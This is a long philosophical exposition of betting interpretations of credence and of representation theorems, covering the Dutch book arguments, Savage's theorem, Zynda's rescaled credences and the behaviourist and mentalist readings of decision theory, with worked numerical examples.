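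De Finetti's use of small stakes deals with Bernoulli's point quite well. Someone with £1,000 and logarithmic utility would price the bet on rain within a fiftieth of a penny of £0.50. But Ramsey had already mentioned people's "reluctance to bother with trifles", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out. The encyclopedia also reports Darrell Rowbottom's observation that a seller receives money at once and may pay out later, while a buyer pays at once and may collect later, so the two sides of a bet can differ in value at the same price. Ramsey's own solution was to measure utility without money.

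Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, gives a more general reason to doubt that credences are dispositions of this sort. The more confident someone is that there is an intruder in her house, the more she would pay for a bet on it, and the more afraid she is. Patients who are confident that they have taken an effective drug tend to improve, which is why drug trials have to control for the placebo effect. It would be a mystery why credences go along with fear and recovery if they were just dispositions to prefer some bets to others, but not if they are states that affect betting, fear and recovery alike.

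### Bets that change what they measure

Ramsey noticed that offering a bet can alter the opinion it is supposed to reveal. He compared this to measuring electric intensity by introducing a charge and seeing what force acts on it, because the charge changes the distribution being measured.

Suppose an insomniac has a credence of 0.95 that she will fall asleep tonight. She knows that if she bet on it, she would probably lie awake trying. Her credence that she would fall asleep if she bet on it is only 0.4, so she won't pay more than £0.40 for a bet that pays £1 if she does. A bet that one will buy no bets today is a more extreme case. Someone may be nearly certain that he won't buy any, but he would be foolish to pay even £0.10 for that bet, because buying it would make him lose it.

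An offer can also carry information. If a stranger at a racecourse is keen to sell someone a bet on the favourite, a sensible person wonders what the stranger knows about the horse.

Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that such cases have a common structure. An agent bets on a proposition according to her credence that it would be true if she made the bet, given that she has an opportunity to make it, rather than her credence that it is true. These two credences are sure to be equal only if the bet would not affect whether the proposition is true and the opportunity to bet is no evidence about it. The first condition fails for the insomniac and the second for the racegoer.

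Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb suggest that the racegoer does not undermine the definition, because the price she will pay matches the credence she has after hearing the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the definition was also supposed to cover the credence she had before the offer, which is the one we were trying to discover. They also describe a bookmaker who makes his customer agree to a price before he tells her whether she will be buying or selling. His offer gives her no reason to change her credence, since she can't tell whether his information makes the event they are betting on more or less likely. But she suspects that he will leave her with the losing side, so she refuses to deal at the price that matches her credence.

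Bets on one's own actions cause a different problem, which Wolfgang Spohn noticed. Suppose someone prefers staying in tonight to going to the cinema, by a margin worth £5. A bet that costs £9 and pays £10 if he goes isn't worth taking, because he would gain only £1. A bet that costs £90 and pays £100 is worth taking, because he can go to the cinema and gain £10. The ratio of price to prize is 0.9 in both cases, so his choice depends on the size of the gain, and we can't read a credence off the ratio. Spohn concluded that we have no credences about the acts we are deliberating about. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that the argument applies equally to what we will do next year, and we surely have credences about that.

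A defender of the definition can say that the insomniac *is* disposed to pay £0.95 but would lose the disposition if someone offered her the bet. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish. Their standard example is a wire that is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, although a circuit-breaker would open at the first touch. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find the reply attractive but think it strange that offering a bet should interfere with these dispositions so often. They add that the reply defeats the purpose of the definition. Bets seemed useful because we can observe them, and we can't observe a disposition that disappears whenever anyone offers a bet.

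Sebastian Enqvist suggested asking what an agent's exact double in another possible world would pay for bets on what happens in this one. The double's bets couldn't affect events here, for example by keeping someone awake, though the offer might still give her information. The problem is that we know how to set up the double's situation only because we already know which credence her prices are supposed to match.

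### Jeffrey's thermometer

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey treated betting prices as a way to measure credences, not as a definition of them. A thermometer can be reliable within a certain range even though it doesn't work outside it. Similarly, a puritan's refusal to bet shows only that we can't measure his credences this way.

On Jeffrey's view, the owner, the puritan and the insomniac can have credences, and we can still learn from ordinary bettors. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that a thermometer has a known range of temperatures, while no range of propositions is safe for betting, since the offer of a bet can be evidence about anything. They are right about propositions, but an experimenter can choose circumstances in which the offer carries no information, for example by drawing the bets by lot. She must assume that her subject believes the draw is fair, but a measurement can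 rely on such an assumption, as with the sprinkler.

Treating betting prices as a measure of credences doesn't support the Dutch book argument for probabilism. A man with credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain might enjoy gambling so much that he pays £0.10 extra for every bet. He then pays £0.90 for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and £0.30 for one that returns £1 if it doesn't, so he spends £1.20 on a certain £1. His credences obey the laws of probability even though his prices don't. A Dutch book may therefore reveal a flaw in using prices to measure credences rather than a flaw in the credences themselves.

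### Why a sure loss should be irrational

Even if none of these distortions affects Ida and her prices reveal her credences exactly, we still need a reason to think those credences irrational. She may never meet a cunning bookmaker, and if she does, she can decline to bet. She might even profit, since she would also *sell* each bet for £0.80, and a foolish bookmaker who bought both would lose £0.60 to her. Hájek calls a book that guarantees a gain a "Czech book". If the possibility of a sure loss counts against Ida's credences, it is unclear why the possibility of a sure gain doesn't count in their favour. Hájek's remedy is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. People with coherent credences (those that obey the laws of probability) can then make sure gains too, if offered good enough prices.

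An agent may also be unable to foresee a guaranteed loss. Suppose she knows that a long formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but can't work out which. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. But if the formula is a logical truth, she is disposed to sell for £0.50 a bet on it that is certain to cost her £1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes such cases to show that rational credences should sometimes follow the evidence even when this breaks the laws of probability. One can reply that the laws describe an ideal reasoner, but then we need to know why people who aren't ideal should imitate one.

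The argument also assumes that Ida will accept both bets because she would accept either. Once she has bought the bet on rain, she can see that buying the other would turn a possible win into a certain loss of £0.60. If she cares about her total, she will refuse. Schwarz notes that the Dutch book for the law about sums involves at least three bets, and that it isn't clear why someone who cares about the net result should make them all. Philosophers call this the package principle objection. Sensible people refuse some packages of bets even when they would accept each bet alone. The encyclopedia's example is a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two wagers but not on both, because he might then have to walk home.

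Assuming that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts comes close to assuming the conclusion. A bet on one horse together with a bet on another pays exactly what a single bet on "one of the two" would pay. If the package is worth the sum of its parts, and the single bet is worth the same as the package, then the price of the single bet must be the sum of the other two prices. The law about sums then follows for prices without any mention of a bookmaker or a loss.

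Incoherent credences can also be an advantage to someone who considers bets one at a time. For example, two books might each guarantee the buyer a profit. One consists of a bet on rain for £0.80 and a bet on no rain for £0.10, so it costs £0.90 and is certain to pay £1. The other has the prices reversed. Ida would accept every bet in whichever book she was offered and make a sure £0.10. No agent with coherent credences would accept every bet in both books, because that takes a credence of at least 0.8 in rain and at least 0.8 in no rain. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each would turn down the £0.80 bet in either book and miss the sure profit.

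The example shows that passing up a sure profit bet by bet isn't always a mistake, so a disposition to accept a sure loss bet by bet is irrational only if it involves some further fault. If the coherent agent may consider the bets as a package, and so accept either book, Ida may do the same and refuse the Dutch book. The example doesn't show that Ida is better off in general. The coherent agent still buys the cheap bet, which has an expected gain of £0.40 by her credences. If both books were available at once, she would buy the two cheap bets for £0.20 and be certain of £1, while Ida would spend £1.80 on all four and collect £2.

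### The same pound at two prices

The two agents differ in a way that doesn't depend on who makes money. The agent with credences of 0.5 values a bet on rain and a bet on no rain at £0.50 each, which adds up to the £1 that the pair is certain to pay. Ida values the same two bets at £1.60 in total when she considers them separately, but at £1 when she sees that together they are certain to pay £1. On Brian Skyrms's reading of Ramsey, the Dutch book is just a way to dramatise this inconsistency. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd".

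This answers the objections about bookmakers, because Ida can refuse every bet and still put two values on the same pound. But it still relies on the assumption about packages. The man who needs his bus fare also values two wagers less together than separately, and his credences may be coherent. Brad Armendt, who defends a similar view, thinks that values generally add up in the cases that matter. According to the encyclopedia, an agent can also break the laws without valuing anything twice, for example by being less than certain of a theorem whose proof she has never seen.

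In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen objects that Ida's inconsistency is in her preferences, and that it is an inconsistency in her credences only if having a credence includes having the matching preferences. A functionalist might say that it does, because part of what makes a state a strong belief in rain is that it leads people to value bets on rain. But by the same reasoning, another part is that it leads people to be at least as confident of "rain or snow". Probabilists who offer the laws of probability as norms have to allow that people can break them, so they have to allow that someone could be confident of rain without being confident enough of "rain or snow". Christensen sees no reason to allow this but deny that someone could be confident of rain without valuing bets on it.

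A functionalist could answer that a belief can survive the loss of some of its normal effects, but not all of them. That is plausible, but it supports Christensen's argument. If any single effect can be missing, so can the willingness to pay £0.80, which therefore isn't a necessary part of having a credence of 0.8.

### Bets that credences sanction as fair

Christensen replaces the betting definition with a normative link, proposing that a credence "sanctions as fair" certain bets. For example, a credence of 2/3 sanctions putting up $200 against a bookmaker's $100. Someone with that credence may have good reasons to refuse the bet, such as a dislike of risk, and need not be disposed to accept it. But other things being equal, he should regard it as fair. The puritan's credence of 0.8 in rain therefore sanctions a price of £0.80, even though he would never pay it.

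The argument for probabilism then has no premise about what anyone would do. If we can work out in advance how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, something is wrong with those odds, and with any single set of credences that sanctions each of them as fair. We can detect this fault without knowing whether it will rain, so it isn't a mismatch between the credences and the world. Christensen compares it to inconsistency among ordinary beliefs.

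The problem of packages returns, because credences that sanction each of several bets may not sanction them all together. In a later version of his argument, Christensen considered only "simple agents", who value only money and value each pound equally. He argued that incoherent credences are defective in a simple agent and must therefore be defective in everyone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a similar argument, using a counterpart who has the agent's beliefs but wants only to increase her wealth. It makes explicit the assumption that if the agent's beliefs are rational by the standard of evidence, so are the counterpart's, because what people want makes no difference to whether their beliefs meet that standard.

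That assumption is plausible, but according to the encyclopedia, the fault in the simple agent may lie in the combination of her credences and preferences rather than in her credences alone. One may reply that wanting only money isn't irrational, so the credences are the natural place to look for the fault. But the combination also includes a rule for turning credences into prices, and the argument depends on that rule.

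Brian Hedden points out that the usual rule assumes that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, which Ida's don't. If she buys a bet on rain for £0.80, she gains £0.20 if it rains and loses £0.80 if it doesn't. Weighting each result by her actual credence in it gives (0.8 × 0.20) − (0.8 × 0.80) = −0.48, so the bet is bad by her own credences. On this calculation, her fair price is £0.50 for the bet on rain and the same for the bet on no rain. At those prices, nobody can make a Dutch book against her with these two bets.

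Christensen anticipated the worry that his link relies on a theory that already assumes the laws of probability. He answered that someone could see which odds match a credence without knowing those laws. That seems right for a credence of 2/3, when we naturally assume a credence of 1/3 in the opposite outcome. It is less clear for Ida, who is as confident of no rain as of rain. Given her credences, even odds seem at least as fair as four to one. Christensen offers his argument as intuitive support for probabilism, not as a proof, and the intuition is doubtful in a case like Ida's.

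## The agent whose preferences fit two accounts of belief

Ramsey avoided the trouble with money by working out an agent's utilities and credences together, from her preferences among gambles with any prizes she cares about. His method was the first step towards representation theorems, which are proofs that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. Many philosophers have hoped that such a theorem would explain what credences are and why they should obey the laws of probability. But the same preferences can also fit a description on which her credences break those laws.

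### Ramsey's method

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey starts with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself. He calls such propositions ethically neutral, though they needn't have anything to do with ethics. Suppose that Nell doesn't care how a certain coin lands, and would rather have an opera ticket than nothing. We offer her two gambles. One gives her the ticket if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the other swaps the prizes. If she thought heads more likely than tails, she would choose the first gamble, and if she thought tails more likely, the second. She is indifferent, so her credence in heads must be 1/2. In symbols, if her credence is x and the prizes have utilities a and b, then

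xa + (1 − x)b = xb + (1 − x)a

which is true only if x = 1/2 or a = b. This gives us one of her credences before we know how much she wants the ticket.

We can now use the coin to measure Nell's utilities. Let nothing have a utility of 0 and the opera 100. If she is indifferent between a concert for certain and a coin flip between the opera and nothing, the concert has a utility of (1/2 × 100) + (1/2 × 0) = 50. Using a coin flip between the concert and the opera, we might find that a play has a utility of 75, and using one between the concert and nothing, that a film has a utility of 25. We can also compare differences in utility directly. Nell doesn't mind whether she gets the opera on heads and nothing on tails or the play on heads and the film on tails, so the opera is better than the play by as much as the film is better than nothing.

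With these utilities we can measure her other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between the play for certain and a gamble that gives her the opera if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The formula that gave us Vera's credence from her umbrella choices now gives us Nell's:

credence in rain = (75 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.75

The choice of 0 and 100 doesn't affect the ratio. If we had assigned −50 to getting nothing and 50 to the opera, the play would have got 25, and the ratio would still have been (25 + 50)/100, or 3/4.

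The method is problematic as a defence of probabilism because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out, it presupposes that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. It also requires a prize at every level of utility we might need. Neth (2025), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, imagines an agent who distinguishes only two outcomes, good and bad. Such an agent could surely be more confident of rain than of snow, but there is no prize of intermediate value that we could offer her for certain.

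### Savage's theorem

Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), requires a rich supply of events instead of a rich supply of prizes. His theory starts with a set of states, which are the ways the world might be, and a set of outcomes, which cover everything the agent cares about. An event is a set of states. An act assigns an outcome to each state, as in "the opera if it rains and nothing otherwise". Every such assignment counts as an act, even if nobody offers it. Roughly, an agent prefers one act to another if it is disposed to choose the first when only those two are available.

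His main conditions on preferences are these:

- The agent can rank all acts. Of any two, she prefers one or is indifferent, and if she likes a first act at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them doesn't depend on what that shared outcome is. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
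- Replacing a worse outcome with a better one never makes an act worse.
- If she would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another, she would still do so if the prize were different.
- She isn't indifferent among all outcomes.
- She can divide the possibilities finely. If she would rather bet on X than on Z, she can split the states into finitely many events so small that she would still rather bet on X than on Z together with any one of them.

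Savage defended the last condition by imagining a coin tossed so many times that adding any one sequence of heads and tails to Z would not reverse the comparison.

Savage says that an agent considers one event more probable than another if she would rather have a good prize depend on it. His conditions guarantee that we can turn this ranking into numbers. Suppose we want to find Nell's credence that her train will be late, and she considers all sequences of coin tosses of the same length equally likely. Three tosses have eight possible sequences. If she thinks the train is at least as likely to be late as any two of them together are to occur, but less likely than any three, her credence is between 2/8 and 3/8. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and she might consider a late train more likely than 307 of them together but less likely than 308, which makes her credence about 0.3. Neth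 compares this with estimating the area of a shape by counting the squares it covers on finer and finer grids.

Savage proved that when an agent meets all his conditions, exactly one probability function represents her as maximising expected utility. Her utilities are also fixed, except for the choice of zero and unit. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, explains the limits of this uniqueness. Savage shows that only one set of credences fits the agent's preferences if she maximises expected utility and her credences are probabilities. He doesn't rule out a different set combined with a different decision rule. Savage also assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state, and without that assumption many probability functions would fit. Finally, the function covers only events, so even if the theorem does everything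 its users hope for, it leaves out some of the agent's opinions. It gives Nell no credence that she will choose a certain act, or that she will end up at the opera if that depends on what she chooses.

### From Savage's theorem to probabilism

Elliott sets out the usual argument for probabilism in roughly this form:

1. If an agent's preferences meet Savage's conditions, exactly one probability function represents her as maximising expected utility.
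2. The preferences of an ideally rational agent meet Savage's conditions.
3. If a probability function represents an agent in this way, it accurately describes her credences.
4. So a probability function accurately describes the credences of an ideally rational agent.

Premise 1 is a theorem. Premise 2 is controversial, especially the sure-thing principle, but it concerns preferences, so people can argue about it without a theory of belief. Premise 3 connects the agent's preferences with her state of mind. A strict behaviourist accepts it because he thinks her credences are just facts about her preferences. Elliott groups him with others who hold that preferences largely determine credences, including philosophers who think credences cause preferences.

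### Nell's other credences

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, constructs a rival to the credences that Savage's theorem would give an agent. He multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1. Nell's credence in rain becomes (9 × 0.75) + 1 = 7.75, and her credence in no rain becomes (9 × 0.25) + 1 = 3.25. On this scale, certainty is 10 and the lowest possible credence is 1. The new numbers break the laws of probability even if certainty is set at 10 instead of 1, because 7.75 and 3.25 add up to 11.

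If we put these numbers into the formula for expected utility, we get inconsistent values. The gamble on rain for the opera comes out at 7.75 × 100 = 775. The play for certain comes out at 10 × 75 = 750 if we treat it as one certain outcome, but at (7.75 × 75) + (3.25 × 75) = 825 if we consider rain and no rain separately. Zynda therefore changes the rule too. For each event, we multiply the credence by the utility of the outcome and subtract that utility, then we add up the results for all the events.

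| Act | Expected utility, with credences 0.75 and 0.25 | Value by Zynda's rule, with credences 7.75 and 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Opera if rain, nothing otherwise | 75 | (775 − 100) + (0 − 0) = 675 |
| Play for certain | 75 | (581.25 − 75) + (243.75 − 75) = 675 |
| Concert for certain | 50 | (387.5 − 50) + (162.5 − 50) = 450 |
| Film if rain, opera otherwise | 43.75 | (193.75 − 25) + (325 − 100) = 393.75 |
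| Nothing if rain, opera otherwise | 25 | (0 − 0) + (325 − 100) = 225 |

Both columns put the acts in the same order, with a tie at the top. Each number in the last column is nine times the number beside it, and this is true of any act. If an event has probability p and its outcome has utility u, it contributes (9p + 1)u − u to the total in the last column, which equals 9pu.

So Nell's preferences fit two descriptions. She could have credences that are probabilities and maximise expected utility, or have credences that aren't probabilities and maximise something else. No choice she could make among Savage's acts would favour one description over the other, so premise 3 needs more support than the fact that her preferences fit the first.

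### A difference of fact or of notation

It is natural to suspect that 0.75 and 7.75 are one credence written in two ways, as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. Alan Hájek, in a reply he called flat-footed, answered that probabilism concerns probability functions as mathematicians define them, and that a function whose values don't add up as the definition requires isn't one. But as Elliott points out in a later paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, this settles the matter only if there is at most one correct way to put numbers on Nell's credences. A credence is a state of a person, perhaps a pattern of connections in her brain, so it can't literally obey an equation. Probabilism has to mean that some probability function accurately represents a rational agent's credences, and that could be true even if other functions represent them too.

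Zynda considers the suggestion that the two accounts differ only in notation. If both sets of numbers describe Nell's credences, he reasons, then only what they have in common can be real. To be consistent, we would also have to include every other set of numbers that yields the same preferences under some rule. He argues that all of these share only an ordering. Nell would be more confident of rain than of no rain, but there would be no fact about how much more. Zynda concludes that representation theorems can support probabilism if we treat credences as qualitative in this way, or if we deny that talk of credences describes anything real. Otherwise we need a further reason, such as simplicity, to think that the probabilistic description is the true one.

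Elliott agrees that Zynda's two descriptions are equivalent but denies that only the ordering is real. He compares credence with length. A two-metre plank and a three-metre plank laid end to end measure five metres. If we instead described a plank of n metres by the number 10ⁿ, we would multiply the planks' numbers to get the total, 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. Addition on the metre scale and multiplication on the other represent the same relation between the planks, so the lack of a shared arithmetical operation does not show that only the order of the lengths is real. Physical laws such as Hooke's law, that a spring's force is proportional to the distance it stretches, would also need rewriting for the new scale, but springs would behave the same way.

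On Elliott's account, two descriptions are equivalent when they meet three conditions. There must be a fixed way to translate each credence on one scale into a credence on the other, and likewise for utilities. The translated pair must always yield the same preferences as the original. And if one theory lets us combine any credences with any utilities, so must the other. Zynda's rescaling meets all three. We translate a credence by multiplying it by 9 and adding 1, the utilities stay as they are, and the two rules always rank acts the same way.

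Other descriptions of the same preferences fail this test. Gus, for example, is an eager gambler with credences of 0.5625 in rain and 0.0625 in no rain. When he evaluates a gamble, he starts from the worse prize and adds the gain from getting the better one, weighted by the *square root* of his credence that he will get it. The square roots are 0.75 and 0.25. For "the film if it rains, the opera otherwise" he calculates 25 + (0.25 × 75) = 43.75, the same value as Nell. His preferences match hers for every gamble on the weather, although he is less confident of rain and keener on risk. Economists call theories that allow such weighting *rank-dependent*. On their usual interpretation, Elliott says, Gus and Nell differ psychologically, because his attitude to risk affects his choices and hers doesn't. One could instead treat Gus's credence and his eagerness together as one way of having Nell's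 credence, but even then his 0.5625 alone wouldn't correspond to her 0.75.

If Elliott is right, Zynda's example doesn't threaten probabilism, since someone with credences of 7.75 and 3.25 just has Nell's credences measured on an unfamiliar scale. But Gus does threaten the argument from Savage's theorem. His preferences meet Savage's conditions, yet the credences the theorem gives him are not the ones he has. To exclude him, we need a reason to think either that no one could be like him or that it would be irrational to be like him, and Savage's conditions supply neither.

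### Holmes, Moriarty and the missing link

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can't explain what credences are or why they should be probabilities. They start with a case more extreme than Gus. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and then a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain act will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers the act that keeps her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him his old credences, which he no longer has. Such a state of mind may be impossible, but showing that it is would take an additional claim about how credences, desires and preferences are connected, which the theorem doesn't provide.

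Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against the obvious claim that actual people meet the conditions and that the resulting numbers describe their credences and utilities. Some people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. In experiments, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals that suggest people often fail to rank options consistently. Many people's choices in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais conflict with the sure-thing principle. The problem can be set out as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

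| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. But A and B give the same prize as each other for tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we ignore those tickets, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. No utilities can account for both preferences, because if winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B requires 0.11 × U($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), while preferring D to C requires it to be less.

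One can weaken the claim to say that people *approximately* meet the conditions. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, including rank-dependent ones, approximate human choices better. They also object that common sense already recognises a rough match between credences and choices, so the theorem adds little. The choice of theory also affects which credences a person is assigned, since a rank-dependent theory could assign Gus's credences to someone with Nell's preferences.

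A defender might retreat further and claim only that if our preferences met the conditions, the theorem would give our credences correctly. No evidence counts against this, but only because nobody has met a person whose preferences meet them. Someone might come to satisfy the conditions in many ways, including by having probabilistic credences and maximising expected utility, or by being like Gus. The claim also implies nothing about the credences of people who violate the conditions.

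We could avoid all these difficulties by stipulating that "credence" means whatever number the theorem assigns. Most people would then have no credences. Those who did would obey the laws of probability by definition, so it would be pointless to tell them that they should obey those laws.

The argument for probabilism needs only the conditional claim, since it concerns agents who meet the conditions, but that claim is no easier to establish. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who assigns the highest expected utility to drinking a glass of old single malt but prefers to pour it down the sink. If his other preferences fit, he can be represented as maximising expected utility with some puritanical set of utilities. The conditions on preferences then give us no grounds to criticise him, though he is acting against his own desires. The weaker conclusion that people ought to act *as if* they had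 probabilistic credences and maximised expected utility means only that their preferences should meet the conditions, which the argument already assumes.

Meacham and Weisberg think Christensen's attempt to replace premise 3 with a norm does no better. The norm is that a rational agent prefers to stake a prize on whichever proposition she is more confident of. This constrains only the order of her credences. Nell conforms to it with credences of 0.75 and 0.25, but so does Gus, and so would anyone whose credences put propositions in the same order as a probability function. Combining the norm with Zynda's purely qualitative view would solve this problem, because Gus and Nell would then have the same credences, but Meacham and Weisberg think that would lose too much. People hesitate less when choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien than when choosing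 between Bush and Dick Cheney being aliens. Presumably the difference in confidence is much greater in the first choice, and an ordering alone doesn't represent the size of that difference.

### Maher's reading

Patrick Maher accepts the preference conditions but interprets the numbers differently. In a passage that Elliott quotes, he calls attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, the blow to Holmes's head can't have given him Moriarty's credences, because credences that fail to make sense of his preferences aren't a good interpretation of him. The view also implies that an agent really has the credences that the best interpretation assigns, at least when one interpretation is better than the rest.

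Maher's view therefore supports premise 3, but it needs a reason to prefer Nell's description to Gus's. An interpreter might prefer hers because it is simpler, with no square roots and no separate attitude to risk. That policy is sensible when we know someone only through her choices. It is less convincing if Gus tells us that he doubts it will rain but loves a gamble, and his expression suggests he means it. If the interpreter may use this evidence, preferences alone no longer determine which description is right. If he must ignore it, he will sometimes describe people wrongly, unless there is no fact about a person's mind for the description to get wrong. Elliott rejects that last view and holds that credences exist independently of preferences and help to cause them.

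On Maher's reading, an interpreter might also attribute credences to people who violate Savage's conditions, such as someone with Allais's preferences, because an interpretation can be the best available without being perfect. But Savage's proof of uniqueness covers only agents who meet his conditions exactly. For everyone else, the interpreter needs some other way to choose between interpretations.

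### Neth's weaker conditions

Neth aims to measure the credences of people who are partly irrational. He keeps Savage's definition of "more probable" but imposes conditions only on simple bets, in which the agent gets a better prize if some event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. She must be able to rank all simple bets with the same two prizes, and her ranking must not depend on what the prizes are. She must not prefer a gamble on the better prize to having it for certain, or prefer the worse prize for certain to the gamble. If she would rather bet on X than on Y, she must still prefer the bet on X when both bets also win on a third event that can't happen together with X or Y. She must also value some outcome more than another. Neth proves that an agent meets these conditions if and only if her comparisons of probability obey qualitative versions of the laws of probability. When he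 adds Savage's condition about dividing events finely, exactly one probability function matches her comparisons.

The conditions concern only simple bets, so Allais's preferences don't violate them. Someone can also meet the conditions while being unable to rank a career as a doctor against a career as a rock star. She can even meet them while making outright mistakes like the one Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete found in an experiment. Most of their subjects chose a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96 over a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The lottery they rejected gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of $96. Neth can avoid the strange conclusion that these subjects had no credences.

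Neth's theorem also allows us to advise an agent to maximise expected utility. This advice would be pointless if she had credences only because she already did so. Suppose Ann would rather win a dollar if a marble drawn from an urn is red than if it is black. We can infer that she thinks red more likely. She is then offered two bets, each of which pays $2 if the marble is yellow. One also pays $1 for red and the other $1 for black. Neth's conditions allow her to prefer the bet that pays for black, and we can tell her that this is a mistake by her own opinions.

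This is a good but incomplete answer to the complaint that real people violate the conditions. Neth admits that someone who prefers a risky bet to a certain prize because they love the thrill of gambling may still have credences, which his method can't measure. He also sets aside people who can't compare the probability of life on Mars with the probability of rain. The condition about dividing events requires infinitely many states, and he treats it as a condition for measuring precise credences, not for having opinions about which events are more likely.

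On Neth's own interpretation, comparisons of probability are psychologically real and the numbers are a convenient way of talking about them. We can still work out from an ordering how much more confident Nell is of rain than of no rain, provided the ordering includes enough events. If she thinks rain is as likely as six of the eight sequences of three coin tosses, and no rain is as likely as the other two, we can reasonably say that she is three times as confident of rain. Agents with sparser opinions are harder to account for. Elliott's *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* looks for a theorem that makes sense of such ratios where comparisons of confidence can't explain them.

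Neth's theorem doesn't resolve the case of Holmes. He would still rather bet as he did before the blow, so the method would assign him his old comparisons. The method measures credences only in people whose preferences for simple bets reflect what they believe. This assumption is much easier to accept than the assumption that people maximise expected utility, but it is still about what causes their choices.

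### The economists' reading

Many economists would say that no such assumption is needed. In the revealed preference tradition, choices reveal preferences, and credences and utilities only summarise those preferences compactly. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls this the behaviouristic interpretation and contrasts it with a mentalistic one, which treats credences and utilities as psychologically real. Economists typically favour the behaviouristic interpretation, while philosophers typically favour the mentalistic one.

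For an economist of this kind, there is no fact about whether Nell's credence in rain is really 0.75, 7.75 or 0.5625. Each number belongs to a formula that reproduces her choices, and we may use whichever is convenient. To such an economist, Allais's problem shows only that one formula summarises some people's choices badly. This view is coherent, and it may be enough for predicting demand for insurance. But it doesn't give philosophers the conclusion they wanted from Savage's theorem. If Nell's credences just summarise her preferences, then telling her to have probabilistic credences is only telling her to have preferences that meet certain conditions. The summary doesn't bear on whether her confidence in rain fits the evidence of the sky.

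Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing people, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how they should choose. Neth cites him and James Dreier for the view that decision theory is only a theory of consistency, whose sole advice is to obey the conditions. Neth finds this unattractive because nearly everyone violates some principle of rational choice, and such a person needs to know which act to choose given what she already believes.

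Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that economists should be mentalists even when they only want to describe and explain. They compare beliefs and preferences to electrons and electromagnetic fields, which physicists can't observe but treat as real. In their view, mentalism fits the best scientific practice. They reject explaining behaviour by brain processes, and say mentalism doesn't commit economists to it.

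In reply, Clarke argues in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* that there is no sharp line between the two camps, because functionalist hypotheses about mental states collapse into hypotheses about which inputs dispose a person to produce which outputs, and a behaviourist can accept those. This is a serious problem for a functionalist who counts only choices as outputs, since he cannot distinguish Nell from Gus. But credences may also affect how frightened people are and how long they hesitate, as Christensen, and Meacham and Weisberg, maintain. Nell might then worry more than Gus about a leaking roof, even though they would make all the same choices about the weather.

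## The agent for whom money is worth more in some outcomes

For many people, a prize is worth more in some states of the world than in others. Economists call such utilities state-dependent, and Savage assumed that agents don't have them. Rosa, for example, sells ice cream and earns nothing on wet days, so an extra dollar matters twice as much to her if it rains. Her credence in rain tomorrow is 0.5, and she maximises expected utility.

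Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.5, and an extra dollar has a utility of 2 for her if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. A sure dollar has an expected utility of (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.5, while a bet that pays $1 if it rains has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 = 1. So she values the bet at two-thirds of a sure dollar. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it rains will conclude that her credence in rain is 2/3.

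| | Rosa as she is | Rosa as the observer describes her |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Utility of an extra dollar if it rains | 2 | 1 |
| Utility of an extra dollar if it doesn't | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of $1 if it rains | 1 | 2/3 |
| Expected utility of $1 if it doesn't | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Expected utility of a sure dollar | 3/2 | 1 |

In the last three rows, the observer's figure is two-thirds of the true one, so both descriptions rank these options in the same order. They would also rank any other bets on the weather identically. Both descriptions use expected utility, whereas Gus's preferences matched Nell's only because he evaluated gambles by an unusual rule.

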